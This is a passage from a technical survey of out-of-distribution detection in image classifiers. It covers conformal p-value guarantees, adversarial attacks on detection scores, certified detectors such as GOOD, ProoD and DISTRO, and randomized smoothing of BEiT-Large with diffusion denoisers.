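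To test whether larger models have the same problem, Li and colleagues took two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of ID and OOD images, then tested it on held-out images. This "oracle" has information that no real detector would have, but it still couldn't fully separate them on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier could do better. For example, if ID images lie around 0 and OOD images around −3 and 3, a linear score has an AUROC of 50%, while distance from 0 separates them perfectly.

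The second failure comes from irrelevant dimensions. Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation for known and unknown embeddings together, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, and for the ViTs it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The useful directions differed between datasets. On the smaller ViT, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The embeddings therefore contain much of the information needed for detection, but ID images alone are not enough to find it.

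Scores based on the logits do not separate uncertainty about the label from novelty, so they reject known images whose label is uncertain and accept unknown images that the model labels confidently. Li and colleagues found that these scores were no better than chance on the "striped" images from Textures, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because many of those images show zebras.

### Larger models and other remedies

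Scale reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Li and colleagues tested twelve models up to DINOv2's ViT-G/14, which was trained on internet-scale data. On ImageNet-OOD, with the highest logit as the score, FPR@95 fell from 84.6% for a ResNet-18 to 44.8% for ViT-G/14. Even on the largest model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below 100%, and the best AUROC among six ordinary scores was well below the oracle's.

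They also tried training a classifier with an explicit "unknown" class. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of the unknown class were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the model to be uncertain on a collection of outliers. It improved detection on most of the semantic-shift tests, but cut accuracy by over 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed.

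Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how much a model's predictions would vary among the parameter settings that fit the training data. This variation shrinks as the in-distribution training set grows, but unknown objects don't become less common. In a small experiment with three known classes, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data.

Modelling the density of ID images doesn't solve the problem either, because the probability that an image x is OOD depends on the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), and a density model estimates only p_in. Li and colleagues illustrate this with Gaussians of variance 1, centred at 0 for ID and at 2 for OOD. Scoring by the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives 92.1%, because it ranks images by how far left they are and the OOD images are on the right. If the OOD images were centred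 at −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 7.9% and the exact density's would still be 85.5%. The example is a good argument that no density score is best for every kind of OOD image, but it gives little reason to use a worse density model.

### Replies to the criticism

Detectors do work well on many shifts. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an AUROC of 99.8% for the plain Mahalanobis score on a ViT with iNaturalist as the OOD dataset, and an average of 94.3% over six datasets. A score can be useful without measuring novelty directly, as long as it usually correlates with novelty. Li and colleagues show why an operator can't count on that correlation for a new kind of object.

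Pre-trained features can also capture more than the differences between the known classes. Li and colleagues accept that diverse pre-training reduces the problem, and in their comparison of 54 models, pre-training on ImageNet-21K sharply improved detection on ImageNet-OOD. They note that the unknown images also come from ImageNet-21K, so this is a favourable case. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pre-training helped about as much for classes outside ImageNet-21K as for classes within it, which is better evidence that the benefit is general.

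*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues and describes its findings as complementary to theirs. It traces a failure on another near-OOD benchmark to a class that the model had been trained on but the benchmark counted as unknown. Correcting this error raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some failures that look fundamental are therefore caused by benchmark errors, but the study also finds a gap between detectors with and without OOD information.

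### Conformal p-values

It is possible to prove a limit on false alarms without knowing anything about the OOD images. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with any detection score s for which lower means more suspicious. They compute it on n calibration images, which are ID images that played no part in training the detector. The p-value of a new image x is

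p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images with sᵢ ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose that x is also an ID image, drawn in the same way as the calibration images. If there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all n + 1 scores. The p-value is this rank divided by n + 1, so for any threshold t between 0 and 1,

P(p(x) ≤ t) = ⌊t(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ t

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ties only make the p-value more cautious.

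Suppose that 12 of 999 calibration images score no higher than the new image. The new image's p-value is then 13/1000 = 0.013, so a detector rejects it at a threshold of 5% but accepts it at 1%. At 5%, the detector rejects an image if at most 49 calibration images score no higher, which puts the image among the 50 lowest of the 1,000 scores. An ID image has exactly a 5% chance of ranking there.

The proof uses no property of the score or of OOD images, so it can't limit the number of missed unknowns. At a 5% threshold, a score that assigns random numbers satisfies the guarantee but misses 95% of unknown images. At the same threshold, EVA02-L misses far more unknown images on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on NINCO, although the guarantee is the same for both. The p-value is not the probability that the image is ID, because that probability depends on how common OOD images are and how they score.

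### One calibration set and many test images

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The true rate varies from set to set according to a Beta distribution, which is Beta(50, 950) for 999 images and a 5% threshold. About 95% of such sets give a true rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, they are valid at every threshold at once. The adjustment makes detection less sensitive because it raises the p-values, for example from 0.025 to about 0.038 with 1,000 calibration images.

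An operator with many images may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of ID images among those the detector flags. Given a target rate q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m images, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k images with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate below q, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

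This procedure can satisfy its guarantee by flagging nothing. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 images are unknown and the target is 10%. With 999 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 1,000 images score below every calibration image. On average, about 99 ID images score that low, so about 900 of the 1,000 unknown images would have to as well. On NINCO, EVA02-L detects only 83% of unknown images even at the much looser 5% threshold. With 99,999 calibration images, only ten images would have to score below every calibration image.

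Some other ways of combining p-values raise too many false alarms. Fisher's method tests whether a batch contains any outliers by adding the logarithms of the p-values, and it assumes the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the method's false-alarm rate approaches 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

### When the guarantee fails in use

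The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new ID image to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a new camera, a different season or a change in how common each known class is can break this condition. ImageNet detectors often rate sketches of known objects as less familiar than photographs of unknown ones, so a detector calibrated on photographs would probably reject far more than 5% of such sketches. *ConfHit* (2026) cites versions of the method for covariate shift. These weight the calibration images to match the new conditions, but the weights must be estimated. Even without a shift, the 5% limit applies to all ID images together, so a detector could reject every image of a rare class and still meet it.

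*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that unknown images in the calibration set tend to inflate p-values, so the detector raises fewer false alarms but also misses more unknown images. Suppose that 49 of the 999 calibration images are unknown and score lower than all the ID images. At a 5% threshold, the detector then rejects a new image only if it scores below all 950 ID images, and the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.1%. If the unknown calibration images score higher than the ID images, false alarms can exceed the limit instead. ImageNet's validation set, an obvious source of calibration images, contains some unknown images.

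*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) applies conformal p-values to a large vision model. It uses small classifiers on features from DINOv3 and other models to flag generated chest X-rays, with 3,000 genuine X-rays for calibration. One older classifier had been developed using 86 of the calibration patients, so the researchers calibrated it on the remaining 2,914. At the 5% threshold, another classifier rejected only 5 of 500 development images identified with Cheff, a generator of synthetic chest X-rays, while a random score would have rejected about 25.

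## Detectors under attack and certified detectors

Conformal p-values limit false alarms only for images drawn in the same way as the calibration images, and an attacker who alters an image breaks that condition. The attacker can make the detector score an unknown image as known, so the system labels it, or a known image as unknown, so the system refuses it.

### What attacks do to detection scores

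In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried both. They ran PGD directly on the detection score, using eight OOD datasets and letting each pixel value change by up to 8/255 (eight grey levels). The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

| Detector | No attack | Known images attacked | Unknown images attacked | Both attacked |
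|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, softmax | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT, relative Mahalanobis | 95.1% | 42.7% | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| ALOE, softmax | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

An AUROC of 0% means that practically every unknown image scores as more familiar than every known one. The Mahalanobis score degrades most when the attacker alters known images, probably because an embedding can move away from the class means in many directions but must move towards one of them to look familiar. The softmax score degrades most when the attacker alters unknown images, since raising one logit above the rest is enough to produce high confidence, whereas low confidence requires several logits to stay close together.

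The defences ALOE and ATD both train on attacked known images and attacked outliers. ALOE uses them to train a classifier. ATD trains a separate discriminator on features from a robust classifier, and adds artificial features from a generator network. ATD does far better than the other methods, but its 69.3% AUROC is only an upper bound on its AUROC under the worst attack.

The experiments also explain why some earlier defences had looked robust. OSAD, for example, had been tested against attacks on the class label but not on the detection score, and protecting the label does little to protect the detector. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the label, OSAD's classification accuracy fell to 41.9%, but its detection AUROC was still 81.3%. When they attacked the detection score, AUROC fell to 54.4% and accuracy stayed at 77.7%.

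These figures come from CIFAR-sized images, so they don't show how far an attack would lower the AUROC of MCM or NegLabel on ImageNet. There is reason to expect both methods to be vulnerable, because they compute their scores from CLIP embeddings, which attacks can shift. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) finds that the embeddings of attacked images move farther from those of clean images as the attack budget grows, and uses this shift to flag attacked images. As a defence, *RODEO* (2025) proposes an adversarially robust outlier detector.

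### Interval bounds on a neuron

A certificate needs an upper limit on the detection score over every permitted alteration. Interval bound propagation computes this limit by tracking a range for each value in the network instead of a single number. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

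- The lowest output combines the lowest a with the highest b: 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5.
- The highest output combines the highest a with the lowest b: 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.

The neuron's output therefore lies in [0.5, 1.1]. In general, calculating a neuron's upper limit uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. The calculation starts from the pixels, each with a range of ±ε, and proceeds layer by layer to the output. It takes little more computation than running the network normally.

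The result is always valid but can be loose. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(a + b), which lies in [0.5, 0.9], and the next layer subtracts the second neuron from the first. Subtracting the intervals gives a range from 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 to 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. But the difference is a − 2b, which ranges only from −0.2 to 0.4. The interval calculation does not account for both neurons depending on the same a and b. Such errors compound from layer to layer, so the method gives useless bounds for most deep networks unless training keeps the errors small.

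### GOOD: a cap on confidence around an unknown image

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, built this calculation into the training of a classifier. Their method, GOOD, uses softmax confidence as the detection score. The probability of class k depends only on how far its logit is above the others:

pₖ = 1 / Σₗ exp(−(zₖ − zₗ))

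Interval bounds give an upper limit Uₖₗ on each difference zₖ − zₗ over the whole ball of radius ε around an image. Putting these limits into the formula gives an upper limit on pₖ, and the largest of these limits over all k caps the model's confidence. With ten classes, confidence is always at least 10%, and if no logit can exceed another by more than 1 anywhere in the ball, the cap is 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹) = 23.2%. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a GOOD model trained on CIFAR-10 has a certified cap of 22.7% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels.

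During training, GOOD minimises the usual loss on known images plus a penalty on the largest Uₖₗ for each outlier. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein removed the CIFAR images from it, but some of the remaining images showed CIFAR-10's classes. To keep its confidence low around a picture of a dog, a network has to become less confident about dogs in general. The researchers therefore also trained versions that apply the worst-case penalty only to the easier outliers in each batch. For the rest, these versions use an ordinary penalty computed on the unperturbed image.

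They measured the outcome by guaranteed AUROC, which compares each known image's ordinary score with the certified cap around each unknown image. No attack on the unknown images within the radius can push AUROC below it. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones, the results were:

| Training method | AUROC without attack | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
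| Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| GOOD, worst-case penalty on 80% of outliers | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, worst-case penalty on all outliers | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

A guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% is below chance, but it is well above the 11.0% that outlier exposure, the usual training with outliers, reaches under an actual attack. The detector in the last row has a stronger guarantee, but its ordinary AUROC is more than 22 points lower than that of outlier exposure.

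Interval bounds also restrict the classifier. GOOD needs a fairly shallow network, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy of about 90% is several points below that of an ordinary ResNet. When GOOD's developers later used the same code and settings on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

### ProoD: certifying a small discriminator instead

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this restriction by separating the two tasks. Their method, ProoD, trains a small network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability q(x) that an image is in-distribution. A separate classifier estimates the class probabilities p(y | x, in) on the assumption that it is. If the image is OOD, the model assigns 1/K to each of the K classes. The combined probability is

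p(y | x) = p(y | x, in) · q(x) + (1/K) · (1 − q(x))

An attacker may be able to push the classifier's probability to 1, but no higher. Suppose that interval bounds prove q ≤ Q for every image within the radius. The right-hand side is then largest when the classifier's probability is 1 and q = Q, so

p(y | x) ≤ Q + (1 − Q)/K = ((K − 1)/K) · Q + 1/K

With ten classes and Q = 0.2, the cap is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. The proof's only assumption about the classifier is that its probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the classifier can have any architecture. Only the discriminator needs interval bounds. It has five convolutional layers and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's network.

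The same formula also limits confidence on known images, which is a problem because the discriminator separates known from unknown images only roughly. Meinke and colleagues trained it as if half of all images were OOD, so its estimates of q tend to be low. To correct for this, they add a constant Δ to the discriminator's output before converting that output to a probability. For CIFAR-10 they chose Δ = 3, which multiplies the odds of "in" by e³ ≈ 20. A bound of Q = 0.2 then becomes 0.83, and the cap on confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

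The choice of Δ therefore trades ordinary detection against guaranteed detection. With house numbers as the unknown images, the discriminator alone had an AUROC of 72.6% without attack and a guaranteed AUROC of 65.6%. The combined model with Δ = 3 had 98.3% and 53.3%. Its classification accuracy was 95.0%, the same as without a guarantee, but "almost for free" is a generous description because its guaranteed AUROC was 12 points lower than the discriminator's.

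ProoD's guarantees are tight. On every OOD dataset, the AUROC under attack was within 1.4 points of the guaranteed AUROC, and the true worst case lies between the two. Attacks alone give much less reliable estimates of the worst case. ACET, a defence that trains on attacked outliers but has no certificate, had an AUROC under attack of 88.0% on house numbers in the GOOD experiments and 4.6% in the ProoD experiments. The two studies trained ACET with different networks and outliers, so the attack does not explain the whole difference. But defences like ACET make the score nearly constant around outliers, so a gradient attack has little gradient to follow, and a weak attack can make a vulnerable detector look robust.

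Like GOOD, ProoD protects only unknown images, so an attacker can still make known images look unknown or change their predicted class. Meinke and colleagues suggest that a known image with a highly atypical perturbation should count as OOD anyway. That is sensible if rejected images merely go to a person, but less so if an attacker can overwhelm that person with false alarms.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

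ProoD also prevents a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 100% in regions where it has seen no data, a problem that arises even without an attacker. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an image x is multiplied by a growing number β, βx therefore eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes at a constant rate. If the cat logit rises by 0.5 per unit of β and the dog logit by 0.2, the gap grows by 0.3 per unit. Ignoring constants, the cat probability is 95.3% at β = 10 and 99.99% at β = 30. In almost every direction, the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing in this way.

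ProoD reverses this by constraining the discriminator's last layer. That layer receives the outputs of ReLU neurons, which are never negative, and all its weights are negative. As β grows, each neuron's output eventually either stays constant or grows steadily. If at least one grows, the discriminator's output falls without limit, q approaches 0, and the combined confidence approaches 1/K, whatever the classifier does. Meinke and colleagues found at least one growing neuron in every case they checked.

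The theorem matters less for ordinary photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. The cause is also specific to piecewise linear networks, which excludes Vision Transformers because attention is not piecewise linear. But the remedy depends only on the discriminator, so it would also work with a Vision Transformer as the classifier.

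### DISTRO: adding a denoiser

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) introduced DISTRO, which keeps ProoD's discriminator and puts a denoiser in front of its classifier. DISTRO adds random noise to the image, then removes it in one step with a diffusion model, a network trained to reverse the gradual addition of noise. The denoising is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation too. Under attacks on known images from CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the classifier's accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 2.7% for ProoD.

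The table compares the three methods at ℓ∞ radii. Franco and colleagues measured the CIFAR results, which are averages over eight OOD datasets, two of them pure noise. The first and last rows come from the GOOD and ProoD papers. Restricted ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal.

| Method | ID data | OOD data | Network | Radius | AUROC without attack | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
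|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Shallow convolutional network, 135 MB | 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| GOOD | CIFAR-10 | Eight sets | Shallow convolutional network, 135 MB | 0.01 | 93.1% | 78.1% | 57.5% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | Eight sets | ResNet-18 and 11 MB discriminator | 0.01 | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| DISTRO | CIFAR-10 | Eight sets | As ProoD, with a diffusion model | 0.01 | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% |
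| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | Eight sets | ResNet-18 and small discriminator | 0.01 | 90.9% | 43.8% | 37.7% |
| DISTRO | CIFAR-100 | Eight sets | As ProoD, with a diffusion model | 0.01 | 90.9% | 62.8% | 37.5% |
| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | ResNet-50 and five-layer discriminator | 0.01 | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

The denoiser raised AUROC under attack by 19 points on both CIFAR datasets but did not improve the guarantee, which comes entirely from the discriminator. The 83.2% may be too high because, as Franco and colleagues note, the random noise makes standard attacks much less effective. A stronger attack might bring it closer to 59.5%.

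Franco and colleagues also report an ℓ2 "guaranteed AUROC" of 89.0% for DISTRO, based on averaging the classifier's output over noisy copies of the image, but this number is not comparable with the others. If p is the highest averaged class probability and is above one half, their theorem caps the confidence at p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution. For p = 0.6 the cap is 0.80, but for p above about 0.66 it exceeds 1 and has no effect. Images with p at or below one half have no certificate, and they give these images a score of 0, which ranks them as the most likely to be unknown. An unknown image without a certificate therefore counts as a success, so the 89.0% is not a lower bound on AUROC under attack.

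A second set of experiments reports a guaranteed ℓ∞ AUROC of 97.6% for ATOM but an AUROC of 62.8% under attack. These values cannot both be right, because an attack cannot push AUROC below its guaranteed value.

### Which unknown images the guarantees cover

Each of these certificates covers only the ball around one image. A guaranteed AUROC summarises the certificates for a particular test set, and it can vary greatly between kinds of unknown image. A GOOD model trained on handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, had a guaranteed AUROC of 99.4% on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. On handwritten letters, its AUROC was 99.0% without attack, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3%. Training does not ensure a low cap for an untested unknown image. Fang and colleagues' impossibility results explain why no such assurance can hold for every kind of unknown image without further assumptions.

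The certificate is also awkward to use on a single incoming image. An operator can compute the cap around it, but the image may already contain the attacker's changes. If the model is highly confident, the operator can't tell whether the image shows a known object or started as an unknown image with a weak certificate.

The guarantees are very weak at practical thresholds. Franco and colleagues computed a guaranteed FPR@95, an upper bound on the share of unknown images that a detector accepts under attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 72.5% for GOOD and 100% for both ProoD and DISTRO, so the bounds do not prove that ProoD or DISTRO would reject any of the unknown test images under attack.

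### Certified detection of attacked inputs

A detector can also look for the attack itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) aim to reject every image that an attacker has altered within an ℓ2 radius ε to change its predicted class (*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*). Such a detector may also reject some clean images.

Their argument uses the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. Suppose that the classifier's Lipschitz constant is L, an original image has margin m, and the altered image has margin m′ in favour of a different class. The alteration must first close the gap m and then open a gap m′ in the other direction. In the ℓ2 norm, a change of size ε can move the difference between two logits by at most √2 · L · ε, so

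m + m′ ≤ √2 · L · ε

The defender does not know m, but m cannot be negative, so m′ is at most √2 · L · ε. The defender can therefore catch every successful attack within the radius by refusing every image with a margin at or below this value. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.42.

On SortNet, a network with a known Lipschitz constant of 1, this rule refused 31.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.3 and 95% at ε = 1. Zhang and colleagues compare the 31.5% with the 59% refused by a rule that rejects images whose certified radius is below ε. But their own robustness formula gives a radius equal to the margin divided by √2 · L, and with that radius the two rules are identical. The lower refusal rate must therefore come from a difference in how they computed the radius, not from the new argument.

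For an ordinary pre-trained network, the only available bounds on L are far too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate a local value for each image. They start from the received image z and run a short attack, within radius ε, to find a nearby image z′ with a lower margin for z's predicted class. Their simpler detector refuses z if

m(z) + m(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε, where L′ = (m(z) − m(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

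Substituting L′ reduces this condition to m(z′) ≤ 0, so the detector refuses an image exactly when its own short attack reaches the decision boundary. This test is reasonable because an attacked image has at least one neighbour within ε with a different label, namely the original. A perfect search would always find such a neighbour, but a ten-step search can miss it.

Their second detector also looks for a nearby point with a higher margin and uses it to estimate L′. They tested it with a pre-trained ViT-B/16 on 500 ImageNet images:

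| ℓ2 radius | Attacked images refused | Attacked images refused with a certificate | Clean images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 72.3% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 | 99.3% | 77.5% | 26.6% |

These radii are small, since even an ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly, moves each value by only about two thirds of a grey level. The certificates also have a serious practical limit, because an operator can't tell which refusals are certified. A detection is certified only if L′ is large enough relative to the original image's margin. The researchers could check this because they had the originals, but an operator receives only the altered image.

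The method does not detect unknown classes. If the classifier confidently labels an unaltered photograph of a saddle "horse", the margin is large and the method accepts the image. The ViT-B/16 results therefore cannot replace certified OOD detection, which none of GOOD, ProoD and DISTRO demonstrates for a large ViT on full ImageNet. ProoD comes closest, with a ResNet-50 and nine types of animal. Its formula would allow a ViT with 1,000 classes as the classifier, but the guarantee would still depend on a small convolutional discriminator. That network would have to separate all 1,000 classes from everything else, and ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was below 60% with only ten classes.

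## Randomized smoothing of a large image classifier

Interval bounds loosen with every layer, so the certified detectors depend on small networks. Randomized smoothing gives certificates for classifiers of any size, because its proof uses only the labels the network gives to noisy copies of an image. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, applied it to BEiT-Large, a Transformer with 305 million parameters, on ImageNet. They put a ready-made diffusion model in front of the classifier and retrained neither.

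### Noise, a vote and a radius

Any classifier f can serve as the base. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes every pixel value independently:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c), where noise ~ N(0, σ²I)

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates them from samples:

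1. Make a small number of noisy copies of the image, usually 100, and note the most common label, A.
2. Make 10,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them f labels A.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label A with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the label that wins the first vote may have won partly by luck. Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 because 90% of a Gaussian's probability lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

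Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that f labels 9,000 of the 10,000 copies "cat". The lower bound p is then about 0.890, and the certified ℓ2 radius is about 0.61. If all 10,000 copies agree, p is the value at which a unanimous vote would have a probability of only 0.1%:

p = 0.001^(1/10,000) = 0.99931, so R = 0.5 × 3.20 = 1.60

No vote of this size can certify a larger radius at this noise level. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum only to 1.91. Doubling σ doubles the radius for the same p, but f then has to recognise much noisier images. Even at σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 128 grey levels. On a 224×224 colour image, its length is about 194, or 120 times the largest certifiable radius.

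### Why the radius does not depend on the network

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the formula for the radius in 2019. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud centred on it. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the image moves the cloud by δ without changing its shape. If f assigns label A to a share p of the original cloud, the proof must establish how far this share can fall when the cloud moves.

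The answer depends on where the images labelled A lie, and the worst arrangement is easy to find. At any point, the ratio of the moved cloud's density to the original cloud's density depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The share of A falls most if A occupies the points where the ratio is lowest. These are all the points behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that region to hold a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p) in front of the centre. Moving the cloud by ‖δ‖ brings its centre closer to the boundary, and the share of A becomes

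Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This lower bound is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 61% of the vote. A can lose its majority only at a length of 0.64 or more.

A linear classifier has such a flat boundary, so the bound is exact for it. Therefore, no proof that uses only σ and p can give a larger radius, although a particular network's true radius may be larger.

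### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Classifiers trained on clean photographs often fail on images with this much noise. Most earlier methods therefore trained the classifier on noisy images. In 2020, Salman and colleagues instead proposed denoised smoothing, in which f removes the noise and then classifies the result. The theorem still applies because it holds for any f. With denoisers trained for the purpose, they certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

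Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters instead. A diffusion model learns to recover an image x from versions of the form

xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · N(0, I)

The timestep t sets the amount of noise, and αₜ falls as t increases. Smoothing produces x + N(0, σ²I), which has no factor in front of x. Multiplying this by √αₜ gives noise with a standard deviation of √αₜ · σ, and it matches the diffusion model's format if

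σ² = (1 − αₜ) / αₜ

The model takes pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles σ. For σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the equation becomes 1 = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ, so αₜ = 0.5. The procedure therefore picks the timestep with that value, multiplies the noisy image by √0.5 ≈ 0.71, and runs the denoiser.

A diffusion model takes hundreds of steps to generate a picture. At each step, it estimates the clean image, mixes the estimate with the current noisy image and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate, which is blurry but mostly faithful to the original. The full process gives sharper pictures with invented details, which can turn one object into another, and each addition of fresh noise destroys some information about the original. Stopping after one step also takes hundreds of times less computation, which matters when each certificate needs 10,000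 denoised images.

The random noise added during sampling seems to do more harm than the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, a sampler that takes 18 steps without adding noise did better than a single step, though it runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. At σ = 1, it raised a ViT's accuracy on the denoised images from 50.8% to 54.0% and a convolutional network's from 35.8% to 53.8%.

Diffusion models also make better denoisers because they train on many noise levels. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Carlini and colleagues trained one model only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise levels. At σ = 0.5, a ViT correctly classified 60.1% of the images denoised by the single-level model and 72.3% of those denoised by the full-range model.

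### Results for BEiT-Large

Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 ImageNet images at three noise levels. The first results column gives the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without abstaining, and the other columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | **71.1%** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
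| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | **54.3%** | **38.1%** | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | **29.5%** | **13.1%** |

The zeros occur because the number of copies in the vote limits the radius it can certify. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of at most 0.80 at the lowest noise level, 1.60 at the middle one and 3.20 at the highest. Certifying a radius of 3.0 therefore requires the highest noise level and the same label on at least 9,997 of the 10,000 copies.

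The values in bold are the best in each column. The 71.1% was 14 percentage points above the best earlier result at that radius, while at radius 3.0 an earlier method had reached 23.4%. No single σ gives all the bold values. Getting 29.5% at radius 2.0 requires σ = 1, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 60.0%, compared with 88.6% for BEiT-Large without smoothing. At this σ, 50.0% of images have a certificate at radius 0.5.

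### Combining noise levels in one classifier

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, object to reporting the best noise level for each radius, because this assumes that someone already knows which level suits each image. They propose a single classifier that selects the noise level for each image. It starts with the highest level and accepts the winning label if it has more than half the vote. Otherwise, it moves to the next level down.

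The certificate for this cascade also has to rule out attacks that change the outcome of an earlier vote. Suppose the vote at σ = 1 has no majority, and the vote at σ = 0.5 gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.95. The second vote alone would certify a radius of 0.5 × 1.64 = 0.82. But an attacker might create a majority for "dog" at σ = 1, and the cascade would then never reach the second vote. If "dog" has a probability of at most 0.3 at σ = 1, this takes a perturbation of at least 1 × Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52. The cascade's certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.52.

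Jeong and Shin tested the cascade with a ViT-B/16. They also fine-tuned the diffusion model because it sometimes draws the same wrong object regardless of the noise, apparently influenced by the background. The wrong label can then get a confident majority of the votes, which stops the cascade too early. If two noisy copies of a training image get the same wrong label, the fine-tuning makes their predictions less similar.

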